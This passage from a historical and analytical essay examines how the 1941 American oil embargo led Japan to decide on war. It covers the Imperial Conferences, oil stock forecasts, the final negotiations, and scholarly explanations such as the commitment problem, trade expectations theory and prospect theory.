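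The strategy agreed in August did not include the attack on Pearl Harbor, which Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, had conceived in January and developed separately. The navy tested his plan in secret during war games in Tokyo from 10 to 13 September. The games suggested that it could work, but many officers thought it too risky because the American fleet might be at sea on the day, or someone might spot the Japanese ships on the long voyage to Hawaii. Yamamoto argued that the southern advance could not succeed unless Japan destroyed the American fleet, and he threatened to resign. The naval staff gave way in mid-October.

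Japan's planners hoped to keep the United States from attacking for eighteen months to two years while they captured the south and fortified a ring of islands running from the Kurils, north of Japan, through Wake and the Marshalls to Java and Sumatra. They did not expect to conquer the United States, but believed it would then accept a negotiated peace rather than fight its way through. They had to move quickly, partly because the army needed most of its strength elsewhere. It could spare 11 of its 51 divisions and 700 of its 1,500 front-line aircraft for the south.

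### The September deadline and the fall of Konoe

Konoe still hoped to avoid war. On 6 August his ambassador in Washington proposed that Konoe meet Roosevelt. General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, agreed only on condition that Konoe use the meeting to press for the southern advance. On 17 August the Americans replied that the two governments would have to settle their main differences first. The reply strengthened the army's belief that talking was useless.

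The Imperial Conference of 6 September decided that Japan would continue to negotiate while completing preparations for war by late October. If the negotiations had no prospect of success by early October, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war", according to *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, a translation made for the Tokyo war crimes trial. Morton notes that Konoe apparently did not take this clause as a decision for war, but Tojo did.

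At the conference Nagano no longer argued for a settlement. According to *Japan's Search for Oil*, a chapter of Robert Goralski and Russell Freeburg's history of oil in wartime, he told the emperor that without war the nation's fate was sealed, and that war might ruin it too. His estimate of the oil supply had not improved since July, but he now expected diplomacy to fail, and if Japan was going to fight, he wanted it to start while the fleet still had fuel.

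In *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, Suzuki said that Japan's liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians. He said that if Japan secured the key points in the south within three or four months, it could begin to obtain oil, rubber, tin and aluminium ore after about six months, and make full use of them after two years. He also warned that war would at first cut Japan's production to about half, mainly because it would take ships away from trade.

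The emperor showed the court's doubts by breaking his customary silence. He read a poem in which his grandfather, Emperor Meiji, asked why there was strife in the world if all peoples were brothers. His listeners understood it as a plea for diplomacy, but he approved the policy and its deadline.

Japan's negotiating terms made a diplomatic settlement unlikely. The conference's minimum demands were that Britain and the United States stop aiding China, build no new bases in the region and resume trade. In return, Japan would advance no further from Indochina except into China, leave Indochina after a general peace, and guarantee the neutrality of the Philippines. The United States also wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from China, which Japan did not offer to do.

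On 24 September the two chiefs of staff demanded a choice between peace and war by 15 October. In their letter, printed in *Shift of Emphasis*, they explained that the army wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked Manchuria in the spring. That meant starting by mid-November, and the forces needed about a month's notice. The first troops had begun moving the day before the letter. The chiefs also argued that each day of delay hurt Japan because of American preparations.

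Konoe tried once more on 12 October, when he invited the war, navy and foreign ministers and Suzuki to his home. According to JACAR, he and the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, suggested withdrawing troops from China, but Tojo strongly opposed it. The navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, would not commit himself. Two days later Konoe told Tojo that Japan ought to give in temporarily to avoid war. Tojo refused again, and the cabinet fell.

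Oikawa's silence mattered because the navy would have to fight the Americans at sea. If he had said openly that the navy could not win, the army would have found it much harder to insist on war. But the navy had named the United States as its main enemy for decades and had built its fleet accordingly, so admitting this would have been humiliating. Army leaders would not give up China to save the navy's oil.

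The emperor appointed Tojo, the army's leading opponent of withdrawal, as prime minister on Kido's recommendation. He instructed Tojo to reconsider the whole question without regard to the decision of 6 September, which left Tojo formally free to choose peace.

### How long the oil would last

Tojo's government reviewed its position in Liaison Conferences from 23 to 30 October, and on the final day Suzuki presented an oil forecast. *Shift of Emphasis* gives his figures in tons, including a stock of 8.4 million in Japan. The unit was probably kilolitres, which would make the stock about 53 million barrels, close to the 50 million that *Japan's Search for Oil* gives for September.

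If Japan stayed at peace and kept to the reduced rate of 75,000 barrels a day reported in the same chapter, 50 million barrels would last 22 months. Wells in Japan and Formosa (now Taiwan) had produced about 8,000 barrels a day in the late 1930s, enough to stretch the supply to about two years. Suzuki told the conference that synthetic fuel plants could not contribute significantly. This estimate agrees with Tojo's statement on 5 November, quoted by Record, that in two years there would be no petroleum for military use and ships would stop moving.

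Suzuki warned in September that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. He may have been counting only civilian stocks, since the army and navy held their own.

Suzuki forecast the following for a war beginning in early December. The figures for use are not in the monograph but are calculated from the other figures.

| Year of war | Stock at start (million kilolitres) | Expected from the Indies | Implied use | Stock at end |
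|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

The high figure for the first year may include a reserve that the planners had set aside. At the end of the second year, Japan would have 150,000 kilolitres left, enough for about eleven days. In the projections, Japan had enough oil only if it captured the oilfields within four or five months, repaired them on schedule and brought the oil home.

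By the same figures, Japan could not safely wait, even with two years of oil. In four more months of peace, it would use about 1.45 million kilolitres at 75,000 barrels a day. It would then begin the second year of war with 1.1 million kilolitres instead of 2.55 million. During that year it would burn about 200,000 kilolitres a month more than it received from the Indies, so the stock would run out in five or six months. Suzuki likewise told the conference that if war began in March, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year, and Japan would be unable to go on fighting.

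| Choice | How long Japan's oil would last |
|---|---|
| Make a settlement and buy American oil again | As long as the United States kept selling |
| Wait without fighting | 22 to 24 months from September 1941 |
| Fight without capturing new oil | About 18 months, by Nagano's estimate in July |
| Fight from December and capture the Indies | Indefinitely, but with almost nothing left in late 1943 |
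| Fight from March 1942 and capture the Indies | Until about September 1943 |

So although Japan had enough oil for about two years, it had to start a war within a few months, before the end of 1941, to have a reasonable chance of replacing that oil.

The deadline was less exact than the arithmetic implies. The military chiefs had demanded a decision by 15 October but then accepted one in November. Oil was only one reason for haste. Morton writes that by March, American naval strength and reinforcements in the Philippines would have made the plan extremely hazardous. December and January offered good tides and moonlight for landings. Without the embargo, however, these military considerations would have affected the timing of an attack but would not have given Japan a reason to go to war.

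### Forecasts of defeat

Japan's leaders had plenty of warnings that they would lose a long war. Early in 1941 the War Ministry's Economic Mobilization Bureau compared two cases for the army. If Japan went to war that spring, the bureau predicted heavy shipping losses, acute fuel shortages by the third year and the paralysis of entire industries. If Japan stayed at peace but lost all trade with Britain and the United States, the bureau expected the shortage of liquid fuel to be fatal to the country. It concluded that Japan would be better off fighting, according to *Japan's Search for Oil*. It did not compare either case with the best economic option, a settlement that kept the oil flowing.

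That summer the Total War Research Institute, which the government had set up in October 1940, ran a more elaborate exercise. About 35 trainees from the ministries, the armed forces and private companies, most of them in their thirties, acted as a cabinet and worked through a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would win at first, run short of ships and materials as the war dragged on, and lose, with the Soviet Union joining its enemies near the end. They presented this to Konoe, Tojo and other ministers in late August. By the trainees' later accounts, Tojo answered that this was only a desk exercise, that real wars depended on unexpected events, and that Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 without being sure of victory. He told them not to discuss their results outside.

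Morton, by contrast, writes that the institute's studies called for an invasion of the Indies in November and surprise attacks on British and American possessions in December, and that they helped the army and navy agree on a strategy. The two accounts are compatible, because the trainees had to assume a war to study how the economy would bear it, and leaders could use the exercise's timetable while ignoring its predicted outcome.

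Yamamoto was equally pessimistic, although he had designed the attack on Pearl Harbor. About two months before the attack, in a passage Record quotes, he predicted a war of several years in which Japan would use up its materials and be unable to replace its ships. He added, "We must not start a war with so little chance of success." He intended his plan to improve poor odds and never claimed that a single attack could win the war.

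These warnings changed few minds, partly because the leaders already accepted much of what the forecasters predicted. The forecasters could show that Japan would lose if the war was long, but could not prove that it would be. Tojo and Nagano did not claim that Japan could defeat the United States outright, but were counting on a German victory in Europe, or at least a long war there, and on Americans tiring of the fight.

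### The choice in November

On 1 November a Liaison Conference argued over the choices for most of a day. The finance minister, Okinori Kaya, asked whether the American fleet would attack if Japan waited for three years. Nagano said he did not know. Kaya and the new foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, doubted it would, and Togo saw no need to go to war now. Nagano replied that in three years the enemy would have more warships and stronger defences in the south, so if Japan was going to fight, it should fight at once.

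Nagano's reply showed only that a later war would go worse for Japan, not that war was coming. But Kaya and Togo had no answer to the oil problem, and both eventually accepted the decision to prepare to attack in early December and make one more attempt to negotiate.

The Imperial Conference of 5 November confirmed this policy. General Gen Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, told Hara that Japan would need about 50 days to conquer the Philippines, 100 for Malaya and 150 for the Indies. Nagano put American naval strength at 10 to Japan's 7.5, but said that only 60% of the American force was in the Pacific. By those figures, the Japanese fleet was stronger than the American forces it would meet first. Suzuki now told the conference that, with the resources of the south, Japan had an excellent prospect of sustaining a long war, although his own forecast showed oil stocks falling to eleven days'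 supply at their lowest point.

Tojo argued that waiting threatened Japan's rank among nations as well as its fuel supply. In the statement that Record quotes, he said that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it "just sat tight". The army thought that giving up China would also lower Japan's rank. Leaders feared that if they yielded there, the Americans would use the same pressure to push them out of Manchuria and Korea.

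### The last negotiations

The November conference approved two offers to Washington. Under Proposal A, Japan would withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of a peace settlement but keep garrisons in north China, Inner Mongolia and Hainan for a "necessary period". Morton reports that this meant about 25 years. Japan would also leave Indochina after peace in China, accept equal trading rights in China if the same principle applied worldwide, and decide for itself what its alliance with Germany required. Ambassador Nomura delivered the proposal on 7 November. The Americans rejected it about a week later because they found the promise of withdrawal too vague and disagreed with the trade terms.

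Nomura and a second envoy, Saburo Kurusu, presented Proposal B on 20 November. It set aside most of the China dispute. Neither country would advance by force in Southeast Asia or the South Pacific, and Japan would move its troops from southern to northern Indochina. In return, the United States would restore trade to its pre-freeze level, supply oil, help Japan obtain materials from the Dutch East Indies, and do nothing to obstruct peace between Japan and China. The last condition amounted to ending American aid to China. Secretary of State Hull thought accepting the proposal would be "virtually a surrender". He knew it was Tokyo's final offer because American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic cables.

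Hull's department drafted a three-month deal in reply, known as the modus vivendi. Japan would leave southern Indochina and keep no more than 25,000 troops in the north, and the United States would allow limited trade, including some oil for civilian use. The American army and navy supported it because they wanted time to reinforce the Philippines. General Leonard Gerow, head of the army's war planning, wrote that even a temporary peace would allow time to finish that work.

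The American and Japanese offers both traded a Japanese withdrawal from southern Indochina for some oil, but they differed over how much oil and over China. On 25 November Hull and the service secretaries still leaned towards sending the American draft. China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, protested bitterly, and Churchill supported him in a cable. Hull decided that Japan was unlikely to accept and that the offer was not worth the damage to Chinese morale. Roosevelt agreed to drop it.

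It is uncertain whether the temporary deal could have prevented the war. It would have lasted until the end of February, almost exactly when Suzuki thought it would be too late to start fighting. Its civilian oil ration would not have refilled the navy's tanks. Tojo's government would therefore have had to give up its best opportunity to attack in return for three months of talks, with no promise of oil afterwards. But a delay might have let Tokyo see that the German army had failed to take Moscow, which would have weakened one of the main assumptions behind the war.

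On 26 November, Hull gave the Japanese envoys a reply that contained only proposals for a general settlement. Under these, Japan would withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina, support no Chinese government except Chiang's, and in effect abandon its obligations to Germany and Italy. The United States would then unfreeze Japanese assets and negotiate a trade agreement. The note set no deadline, but officials in Tokyo saw it as an ultimatum.

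Part of the note's effect came from its failure to define China. *Shift of Emphasis* treats the note as a demand to leave Manchuria, which Japan had controlled since 1931. At the Imperial Conference of 1 December, Hara asked whether the Americans meant that. Togo, the foreign minister, answered that he was not sure but believed they did. Nobody had asked Washington to clarify. The army would probably have rejected even a narrower demand, since it had refused to leave China proper when Konoe proposed it in October.

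The carriers bound for Pearl Harbor sailed from the Kurils on 26 November, before the US note reached Tokyo, so the note did not set the attack in motion. The carriers had instructions to turn back if the talks succeeded. A Liaison Conference decided on war on 27 November. At a meeting of former prime ministers a few days later, Konoe asked why Japan could not carry on "with broken economic relations but without war". Tojo answered that this would lead to gradual impoverishment.

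On 1 December the Imperial Conference approved war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, with the emperor present but silent. Hara said that early victory was beyond doubt but a long war would be extremely difficult, because Japan could not stockpile enough materials. He consented because he saw no alternative, and urged the government to end the war as soon as possible. Tojo promised to call off the attack if Washington accepted Japan's terms in time.

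### What happened to the oil

The first part of the plan went better than expected. Sugiyama had allowed 150 days for the Indies, but Dutch forces on Java surrendered in March 1942, three months after the war began. Japanese crews also repaired the damaged wells faster than the Planning Board had assumed. The figures below compare the Board's forecast with the approximate amount of oil that reached Japan.

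| Year | Forecast supply from the Indies (million kilolitres) | Reached Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 1943 | 2.60 | 2.3 |
| 1944 | 5.30 | 0.8 |

The comparison is rough, because the navy burned some oil in the south without shipping it home, and the forecast years began in December. Japan received about twice the forecast amount in the first year and nearly the full amount in the second. In the third year, when the Indies were supposed to cover all its needs, it received about 15% of the forecast.

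The oilfields were still producing, but Japan was losing the ships it needed to carry the oil. The Planning Board had expected to lose between 800,000 and one million gross tons of shipping a year and to replace about 600,000. According to a footnote in *Shift of Emphasis*, losses exceeded construction by the end of the second year. In 1944, as American submarines and aircraft hunted tankers on the route past the Philippines, Japan lost nearly four million tons of merchant ships. By the spring of 1945 almost no oil was arriving from the south.

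## Why the embargo was followed by war: explanations since 1945

The war ended with Japan in ruins and under occupation, and many writers have concluded that its leaders acted irrationally in 1941. Record cites the American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, who called the decision to go to war "a strategic imbecility", and the French political thinker Raymond Aron, who thought Japan could avoid defeat only if the Americans were too lazy or too cowardly to conquer it.

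The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, disagrees. He argues that by the usual academic standard, people decide rationally if they consciously choose the best means to a consistent set of aims, and that Japan's leaders appear to have done so. He describes a long and painful debate between "two repugnant alternatives". *No Clear and Present Danger* (Russett, 1972) argues that irrationality is a more plausible explanation when one person decides alone, as Hitler did when he ordered his army to hold Stalingrad, or when everyone involved is under great stress. Japan's leaders took five months over their decision and reopened it several times.

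Leaders can be rational in this sense even if their aims are terrible and their beliefs are false. Sagan's point alone doesn't explain why war looked like the best choice available.

### No acceptable choice

Russett argues that the embargo left Japan's government with no peaceful option it could accept unless the navy, the army or the United States gave way. The navy could accept a settlement or a war, but not waiting while its fuel ran down. The army would not leave China, because its prestige and its power in Japanese politics depended on its position there. The United States would not sell oil again until the army withdrew.

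His best evidence concerns the army. On 12 October the war minister, Tojo, told his colleagues that keeping troops in China "in itself means the life of the Army". He feared that a concession would set off a revolt by extremists. When Konoe resigned, Tojo recommended an imperial prince as the next prime minister, arguing that only a member of the imperial family would have a chance of controlling the army if the government chose peace. Tojo's fear was reasonable, because extreme nationalists had plotted several coups during the 1930s and murdered politicians they thought too conciliatory.

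But this evidence shows only that peace was unacceptable to a particular group of men. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a debate about the political scientist Dale Copeland's book of the same title, Benjamin Fordham points out that assassinations had helped decide who was left to make policy in Tokyo. Other leaders might have cared less about great-power status and chosen differently. Copeland replies that opinion was still divided in 1941, and that those who wanted an agreement with Washington prevailed through three rounds of talks. He is right about the talks, but when Konoe suggested withdrawing troops from China, his cabinet fell within days.

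Fordham's objection to Copeland applies equally to Russett. Record adds that Japan did well in the 1920s, and again after 1945, while depending on good relations with the United States. Leaving China need not have ruined the country, though the army would have lost its position and some ministers might have been killed. Russett's argument is therefore a better explanation of why Tojo's government went to war than of why Japan had to.

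### Fear, honour and mistaken beliefs

Record argues that pride mattered as much as oil. He follows the ancient Greek historian Thucydides in holding that states act from fear and honour as well as interest. Japan's leaders feared economic ruin and could not bear to lose their country's rank. Record relies here on the historian Kenneth Pyle, who finds that Japan had been preoccupied with its standing among the great powers since 1868, when a new government set out to modernise the country.

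Record also blames ignorance on both sides. Many Americans thought Japan was a poor and backward country that could not fight a modern war. Even after Pearl Harbor, several officials, including Secretary of War Henry Stimson, suspected that Germany was behind such a well-executed attack. Japanese officers also stereotyped Americans. Rear Admiral Tasuku Nakazawa thought that a nation of immigrants lacked unity and would lose the will to fight after one severe blow.

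The Japanese misjudged American willpower much more than American industry. Their navy had about 70% of the tonnage of the US Navy in late 1941. They expected the figure to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944, before counting any losses, and Record considers this projection correct. They had no comparable analysis of how the war would end. The military wrote in a paper for the conference of 6 September that an American surrender was almost impossible to expect, but that the war might end through "a great change in American public opinion". Japan then opened the war with a surprise attack on American territory, which immediately united American opinion against it.

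Honour is harder to test as an explanation than ignorance, because Japan's leaders usually gave material reasons as well. The September paper predicted that if Japan yielded, the United States would grow stronger and was "sure to demand more and more concessions". A leader who cared nothing for honour could have refused to yield for that reason alone. The clearest evidence for honour as a separate motive is a statement in September by Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, but that submission would bring "spiritual as well as physical ruin". Yet in July he had advised the emperor to seek an agreement with the United States. His sense of honour had not ruled out a settlement then, so it cannot fully explain why he rejected one two months later.

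### A failure of deterrence

Sagan treats the war as a failure of deterrence. If Japan's leaders weighed risks rationally, American threats ought to have had some effect on them. Deterrence requires the other side to expect punishment if it acts and no punishment if it holds back.

Record criticises American policy mainly on the first requirement. Roosevelt kept the fleet in Hawaii from the spring of 1940, imposed sanctions and sent long-range bombers to the Philippines, but he never plainly told Japan that attacking British or Dutch colonies would mean war with the United States. Churchill asked him for such a warning in August 1941. According to Russett, Roosevelt agreed, but the State Department talked him out of it. Ambassador Nomura instead received an informal statement, for his private reference, that the United States would take "any and all steps" it thought necessary to protect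 its rights.

A clearer warning would probably have changed little. By the spring of 1941 the Japanese army and navy staffs had already agreed that an advance into the southwest Pacific meant war with the United States. American policy failed more badly on the second requirement, because the oil had already stopped and Japan would have gained nothing by merely staying out of the Dutch East Indies.

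The military deployments also gave Japan something to attack. Yamamoto remarked that a fleet close enough to strike Japan was also within Japan's reach. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, later argued that the United States and Britain had made a first strike more attractive by adopting a policy of deterrence before they had the forces in place to support it. Hours after Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft destroyed most of the bombers in the Philippines on the ground.

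Deterrence may have worked better in preventing a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union. In the exchange published by McAllister and colleagues, Patrick Shea notes that after the oil cutoff Japan became less aggressive towards the Soviet Union and returned to negotiations with Washington. But the embargo was at most one reason for Japan's caution, because Japan had already put off an attack at the conference of 2 July, partly because its military intelligence doubted that Germany would win quickly.

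### Falling trade expectations

Liberal scholars of international relations expect trade to discourage war, because war would destroy the gains from trade. Realists, who stress power and insecurity, often expect the opposite, because a state that depends on trade is vulnerable. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, argues that the effect depends on whether leaders expect trade to continue. If they do, they let their country depend on it and behave moderately to protect it. If they expect other states to cut them off, they foresee economic and then military decline, and become readier to use force to secure supplies and markets. He calls this trade expectations theory.

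Copeland illustrates dependence with a country whose economy is worth 100 units without trade and 110 with it. The country specialises in what it sells and stops making much of what it buys. If its partner then cuts it off, its economy falls to 85, below where it started. Its dependence is therefore 25 units, made up of the 10 it gained from trade and the 15 it loses because its economy had adapted to trade.

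On this account, Japan's leaders in the 1930s saw Britain, France and the United States closing their markets, and tried to secure supplies by controlling Japan's neighbours. This made Japan look more aggressive and gave the Western powers new reasons to restrict trade. The oil embargo was the last step in this process. Unlike Russett, Copeland places the origin of the problem years before 1941 and treats the government's fears as a reasonable response to Japan's position rather than a product of Japanese politics.

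McAllister and colleagues print several objections and Copeland's answers. Shea objects that a country can rebuild its industries after a cutoff and return to 100 units, so the damage is temporary. Copeland answers that its rivals will have grown in the meantime, perhaps to 120 or 130, so the country will have fallen behind even if it recovers completely.

Shea also thinks the theory gets the timing wrong. If leaders act on what they expect, Japan should have attacked before it lost its oil, not four months afterwards. Copeland replies that great powers try diplomacy first, and that Japan moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it became clear that Roosevelt would not relent. This reply fits Tokyo's repeated extensions of its deadlines, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any date of attack could count as the moment when Japan's leaders lost hope in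 diplomacy.

Another reviewer, Richard Maass, questions the motive. Japanese leaders had been trying to dominate Manchuria for half a century, and he finds it hard to tell a state that fears decline from one that wants to keep growing. Fordham objects to the broader evidence. Copeland found that his theory helped to explain 65% of the 40 periods of great-power politics he studied between 1790 and 1991. But he chose periods of crisis and war and the years leading up to them, so the sample leaves out great powers that traded and stayed at peace. The theory may well be right about Japan in 1941 and still overstate how often a loss of trade leads to war.

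### Self-sufficiency and the shortage of time

In *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, a ChinaTalk interview, the historian Nicholas Mulder starts with the sanctions that the League of Nations imposed on Italy in November 1935 for invading Ethiopia. Within weeks, German defence planners met to discuss how to protect their own economy from such measures, and Mulder finds a similar concern in Japan over the following years. Neither country had enough oil or other raw materials at home, so full self-sufficiency required conquest, which then provoked the kind of sanctions they had wanted to guard against.

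The war in Europe left Japan more dependent on the United States than it had been in the mid-1930s, because Britain reserved the produce of its empire for its own war effort. American rearmament then began to compete for the materials Japan needed. Mulder thinks Japan would have received somewhat less from the United States in 1941 even without severe restrictions.

He calls the resulting state of mind "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase from the historian Christopher Clark. Leaders who feel it believe that their options are disappearing and that they must act before the last one goes. Mulder says that some Chinese Nationalists, like Japan's leaders, felt this way, and wanted a confrontation in 1937 because they expected Japan to grow stronger every year.

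Fear of sanctions like those the League imposed on Italy may have strengthened Japanese expansion but cannot have started it, because Japan's army had seized Manchuria in 1931, four years earlier. Record points out that the expansion was also self-defeating, because the war in China increased Japan's need for American oil. A feeling that time was short also does not explain why the two governments could not make a deal. Japan wanted oil, the United States wanted to avoid a Pacific war, and an agreement would have left both better off than the war did.

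### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so in principle there is nearly always some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. He argues that the lack of a world government to stop them from using force is not a sufficient explanation. He attributes preventive war to a commitment problem, in which the state gaining power cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it has become stronger. If it could, the change in power would not cause war.

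Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a declining state that is still strong could fight now and secure a certain share of whatever is in dispute. To prevent this, the rising state must promise it at least as much in peace. But once the rising state is stronger, it may want a better deal, and it certainly will if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The declining state foresees this, so it fights while it is still strong.

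The argument can take a simple mathematical form. Suppose that states A and B divide something worth one unit in every period, for ever. A is declining and B is rising. A attacks now if:

p1/(1 − d) − cA > 1 + d[p2/(1 − d) + cB]

The discount factor, d, measures how much leaders care about the future. If d is 0.9, a unit in the next period is worth 0.9 today, and a unit in every period from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A's chance of winning a war is p1 now and p2 from the next period onwards. The winner takes the whole unit in every period. The one-off costs of war are cA for A and cB for B.

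The left side is A's expected gain from fighting now, which is its chance of victory times the value of the prize, minus its costs. The right side is the most A can get from peace. B can give A the whole unit today, worth 1. From the next period on, B is stronger and will keep only promises it prefers to war. A can then get at most what a later war would be worth to it before its own costs, p2/(1 − d), plus the costs B saves by not fighting, cB. A discounts this sum by d because it has to wait for it. If the left side is larger, B cannot make a promise that is both generous enough and believable.

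All the numbers in these cases are invented.

| Case | d | p1 | p2 | Cost to each side | Fighting now | Best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline, cheap war | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | War |
| Steep decline, costly war | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 5 | −2 | 5.95 | Peace |
| No decline, cheap war | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.15 | Peace |
| Steep decline, short-sighted leaders | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | Peace |

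In this model, when the decline is steep and war would do little damage, A attacks despite a 70% chance of losing, because its chance of winning will soon be only 5% and B will then have little reason to offer it anything. If war would do 5 units of damage to each side, half the value of the prize, A accepts peace despite the same decline. A switches from war to peace when the damage to each side reaches about 0.8 units.

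Japan's position in 1941 resembled A's. Its navy was about to fall far behind the American one, and the embargo would weaken it even faster as its fuel ran down. The United States could promise to sell oil again, but nothing could stop it from cutting Japan off a second time in 1943, when the American navy would be much larger. The September paper's prediction that concessions would only lead to more demands describes this commitment problem.

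American officials also had good reason to doubt Japanese promises of restraint toward any country, because a deal that restored the oil would have restored Japan's ability to fight. Powell finds the same mechanism in other disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Copeland argues in his reply to the reviewers that Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union, and that Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place for this reason. But the November negotiations were mainly about China and Indochina, which makes it doubtful that the Soviet Union was the decisive issue.

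The model fits Japan's losses less well. Japan lost far more in the war than it could have gained, so the war was closer to the costly case, in which A keeps the peace. The attack makes sense only with the mistaken belief that Record describes. Japan's leaders hoped the Americans would tire and negotiate, which would have kept Japan's losses bearable. The commitment problem gave them a reason to prefer an early war to a late one, and their misjudgement of the United States made them think they could bear one.

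Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, raise a different objection. The models of Fearon and Powell predict that a rising state will avoid war because it gains by waiting, yet Monteiro and Debs note that weak and rising states do start wars, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War. They also criticise earlier theories for taking economic growth as given instead of explaining it. Whether Japan was rising depends on which country it is compared with. It had been rising for decades, but by late 1941 it was falling behind the United States, so the attack on Pearl Harbor fits the models. The war of 1937 fits them much less well, because Japan was gaining on China and went to war anyway. The criticism about growth matters more for 1941, because Japan's growth depended on goods that its rivals could withhold.

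### Gambling to avoid a loss

The arguments so far assume that leaders weigh gains and losses evenly. In experiments published in 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often do not. Faced with a certain loss or an even chance of losing either twice as much or nothing, most people take the gamble, but when the same sums are gains, most prefer the certain one. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes against a reference point and take more risks when they see themselves below it.

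Japan's leaders tended to describe a settlement as a loss. On the eve of the war Hara, the president of the Privy Council, said that if Japan gave in, it would lose at one stroke what it had won in its wars with China and Russia around the turn of the century, as well as Manchuria. The American proposals did not ask for Korea or Formosa, so the loss Hara described was larger than the one the United States had demanded. Someone who starts from that reference point could prefer even a poor chance of keeping everything to a certain retreat.

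The prospect theory explanation is hard to prove because the commitment model also produces a desperate gamble, with leaders who have no psychological bias. To tell the two apart, a historian would need to know what odds Japan's leaders gave themselves and how much they valued each outcome, and they left no such figures. The choice of reference point is also partly political. Measured against 1936, before the full-scale war in China, a withdrawal would have returned Japan to where it started. Kaya and Togo, the finance and foreign ministers, faced the same losses as Nagano but at first argued for waiting. Prospect theory may describe the mood of the final conferences, but it adds little evidence about why Japan's leaders chose war.

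### If the oil had kept flowing

Russett claims that the Japanese attack "would not have come but for" the embargo. One way to test this claim is to imagine that Japan occupies southern Indochina in July 1941 and the United States protests but keeps selling Japan oil. The quota of low-grade oil that Roosevelt approved would have come close to that policy.

Much would have stayed the same if the oil had kept flowing. As Record stresses, Japan had accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze. The American shipbuilding programme was under way, so Japan's navy would still have had a reason to prefer an early war. Japan would also have known that Washington could stop the oil at any time.

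But with tankers still arriving, Japan would have had no fuel deadline, and Kaya and Togo would have had a much stronger case for waiting. By the spring of 1942, Germany's failure to take Moscow and the American reinforcements in the Philippines would have made an attack look less promising, so a government that had put off war until then might well have put it off again.

Copeland accepts that war was practically inevitable, but he thinks that a Japan with American oil would have attacked the Soviet Union, and that the embargo turned it south. Mulder doubts this because Siberia would not have solved Japan's oil problem. His objection has less force if American oil had kept flowing, since Japan would then have had no urgent oil problem. Even so, the Japanese government had made an attack in the north depend on how the German campaign went, and that campaign was slowing by the autumn.

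Russett's claim therefore holds well for the attack of December 1941, which would have been very unlikely on that date without the embargo. It is much weaker as a claim that Japan and the United States would otherwise never have fought, because Japan was still planning to expand into an area that Washington considered vital to Britain's survival.

### If the terms had been softer

The second test keeps the embargo but changes the terms for ending it. Suppose that in August the United States had offered to restore oil sales if Japan left Indochina and advanced no further, leaving the question of China for later.

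Record argues that it made little sense for the United States to insist that Japan withdraw from China, because it was not prepared to fight for China and its aim was to keep Japan out of Southeast Asia. He writes in one place that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, and in another that it might well have been avoided. The two statements are compatible if the first assumes that Washington would never drop its demand over China. Russett believes that American officials would have settled for a halt to Japan's advance in early 1941, and that they asked for more once the sanctions seemed to be working.

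The offer would have had its best chance in August, while Konoe still hoped to meet Roosevelt and before the conference of 6 September set a deadline. American observers later said that Konoe could not have made the army accept reasonable terms. Russett dismisses this claim as untestable and "a bit like sour grapes". It is untestable, but the army's later refusal to discuss withdrawal makes it plausible. The softer terms would have avoided the problem for a time, because Konoe would not have had to ask the army to leave China.

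Neither side would have had much reason to trust the other. They could have reduced the risk of being cheated by trading in small steps, with a month's oil for each stage of a Japanese withdrawal from Indochina. But this could not have removed Japan's fear of a larger American navy or its dislike of depending on American goodwill. Japan also wanted the United States to stop helping Chiang Kai-shek, so a deal that left this out might have failed.

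Softer terms in August would have had a fair chance of preventing a Pacific war in 1941, though probably not of settling the dispute. By late November they would probably have come too late. Russett gives little weight to a drawback of the deal, which is that American oil would have gone on supplying Japan's army in China, which had been fighting and killing there for four years.

### What the oil cutoff leaves unexplained

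The embargo explains why Japan attacked when it did and why its leaders debated the attack so urgently. It also helps explain why the navy, which respected American power more than the army did, stopped resisting a war it would have to fight.

This explanation does not account for the war in China, which Japan began while American oil was still arriving, or for the army's refusal to leave. By 1941 the army had lost 180,000 dead in China, by Record's figures, and much of its political influence depended on continuing the war.

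The American demand that Japan withdraw from China also needs a separate explanation. Russett thinks that American officials saw Japanese control of China as a long-term danger, that many of them felt a sentimental duty to the country dating from the missionary era, and that some hoped for a great future market there. Existing trade with China does not explain the demand, since he calculates that the embargo gave up an export trade at least four times as large. Washington had objected to Japan's conduct in China for years without doing much about it. Once it made withdrawal a condition for supplying oil, Japan's navy could no longer leave that disagreement unsettled.

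## Embargoes and technology denial that did not end in war

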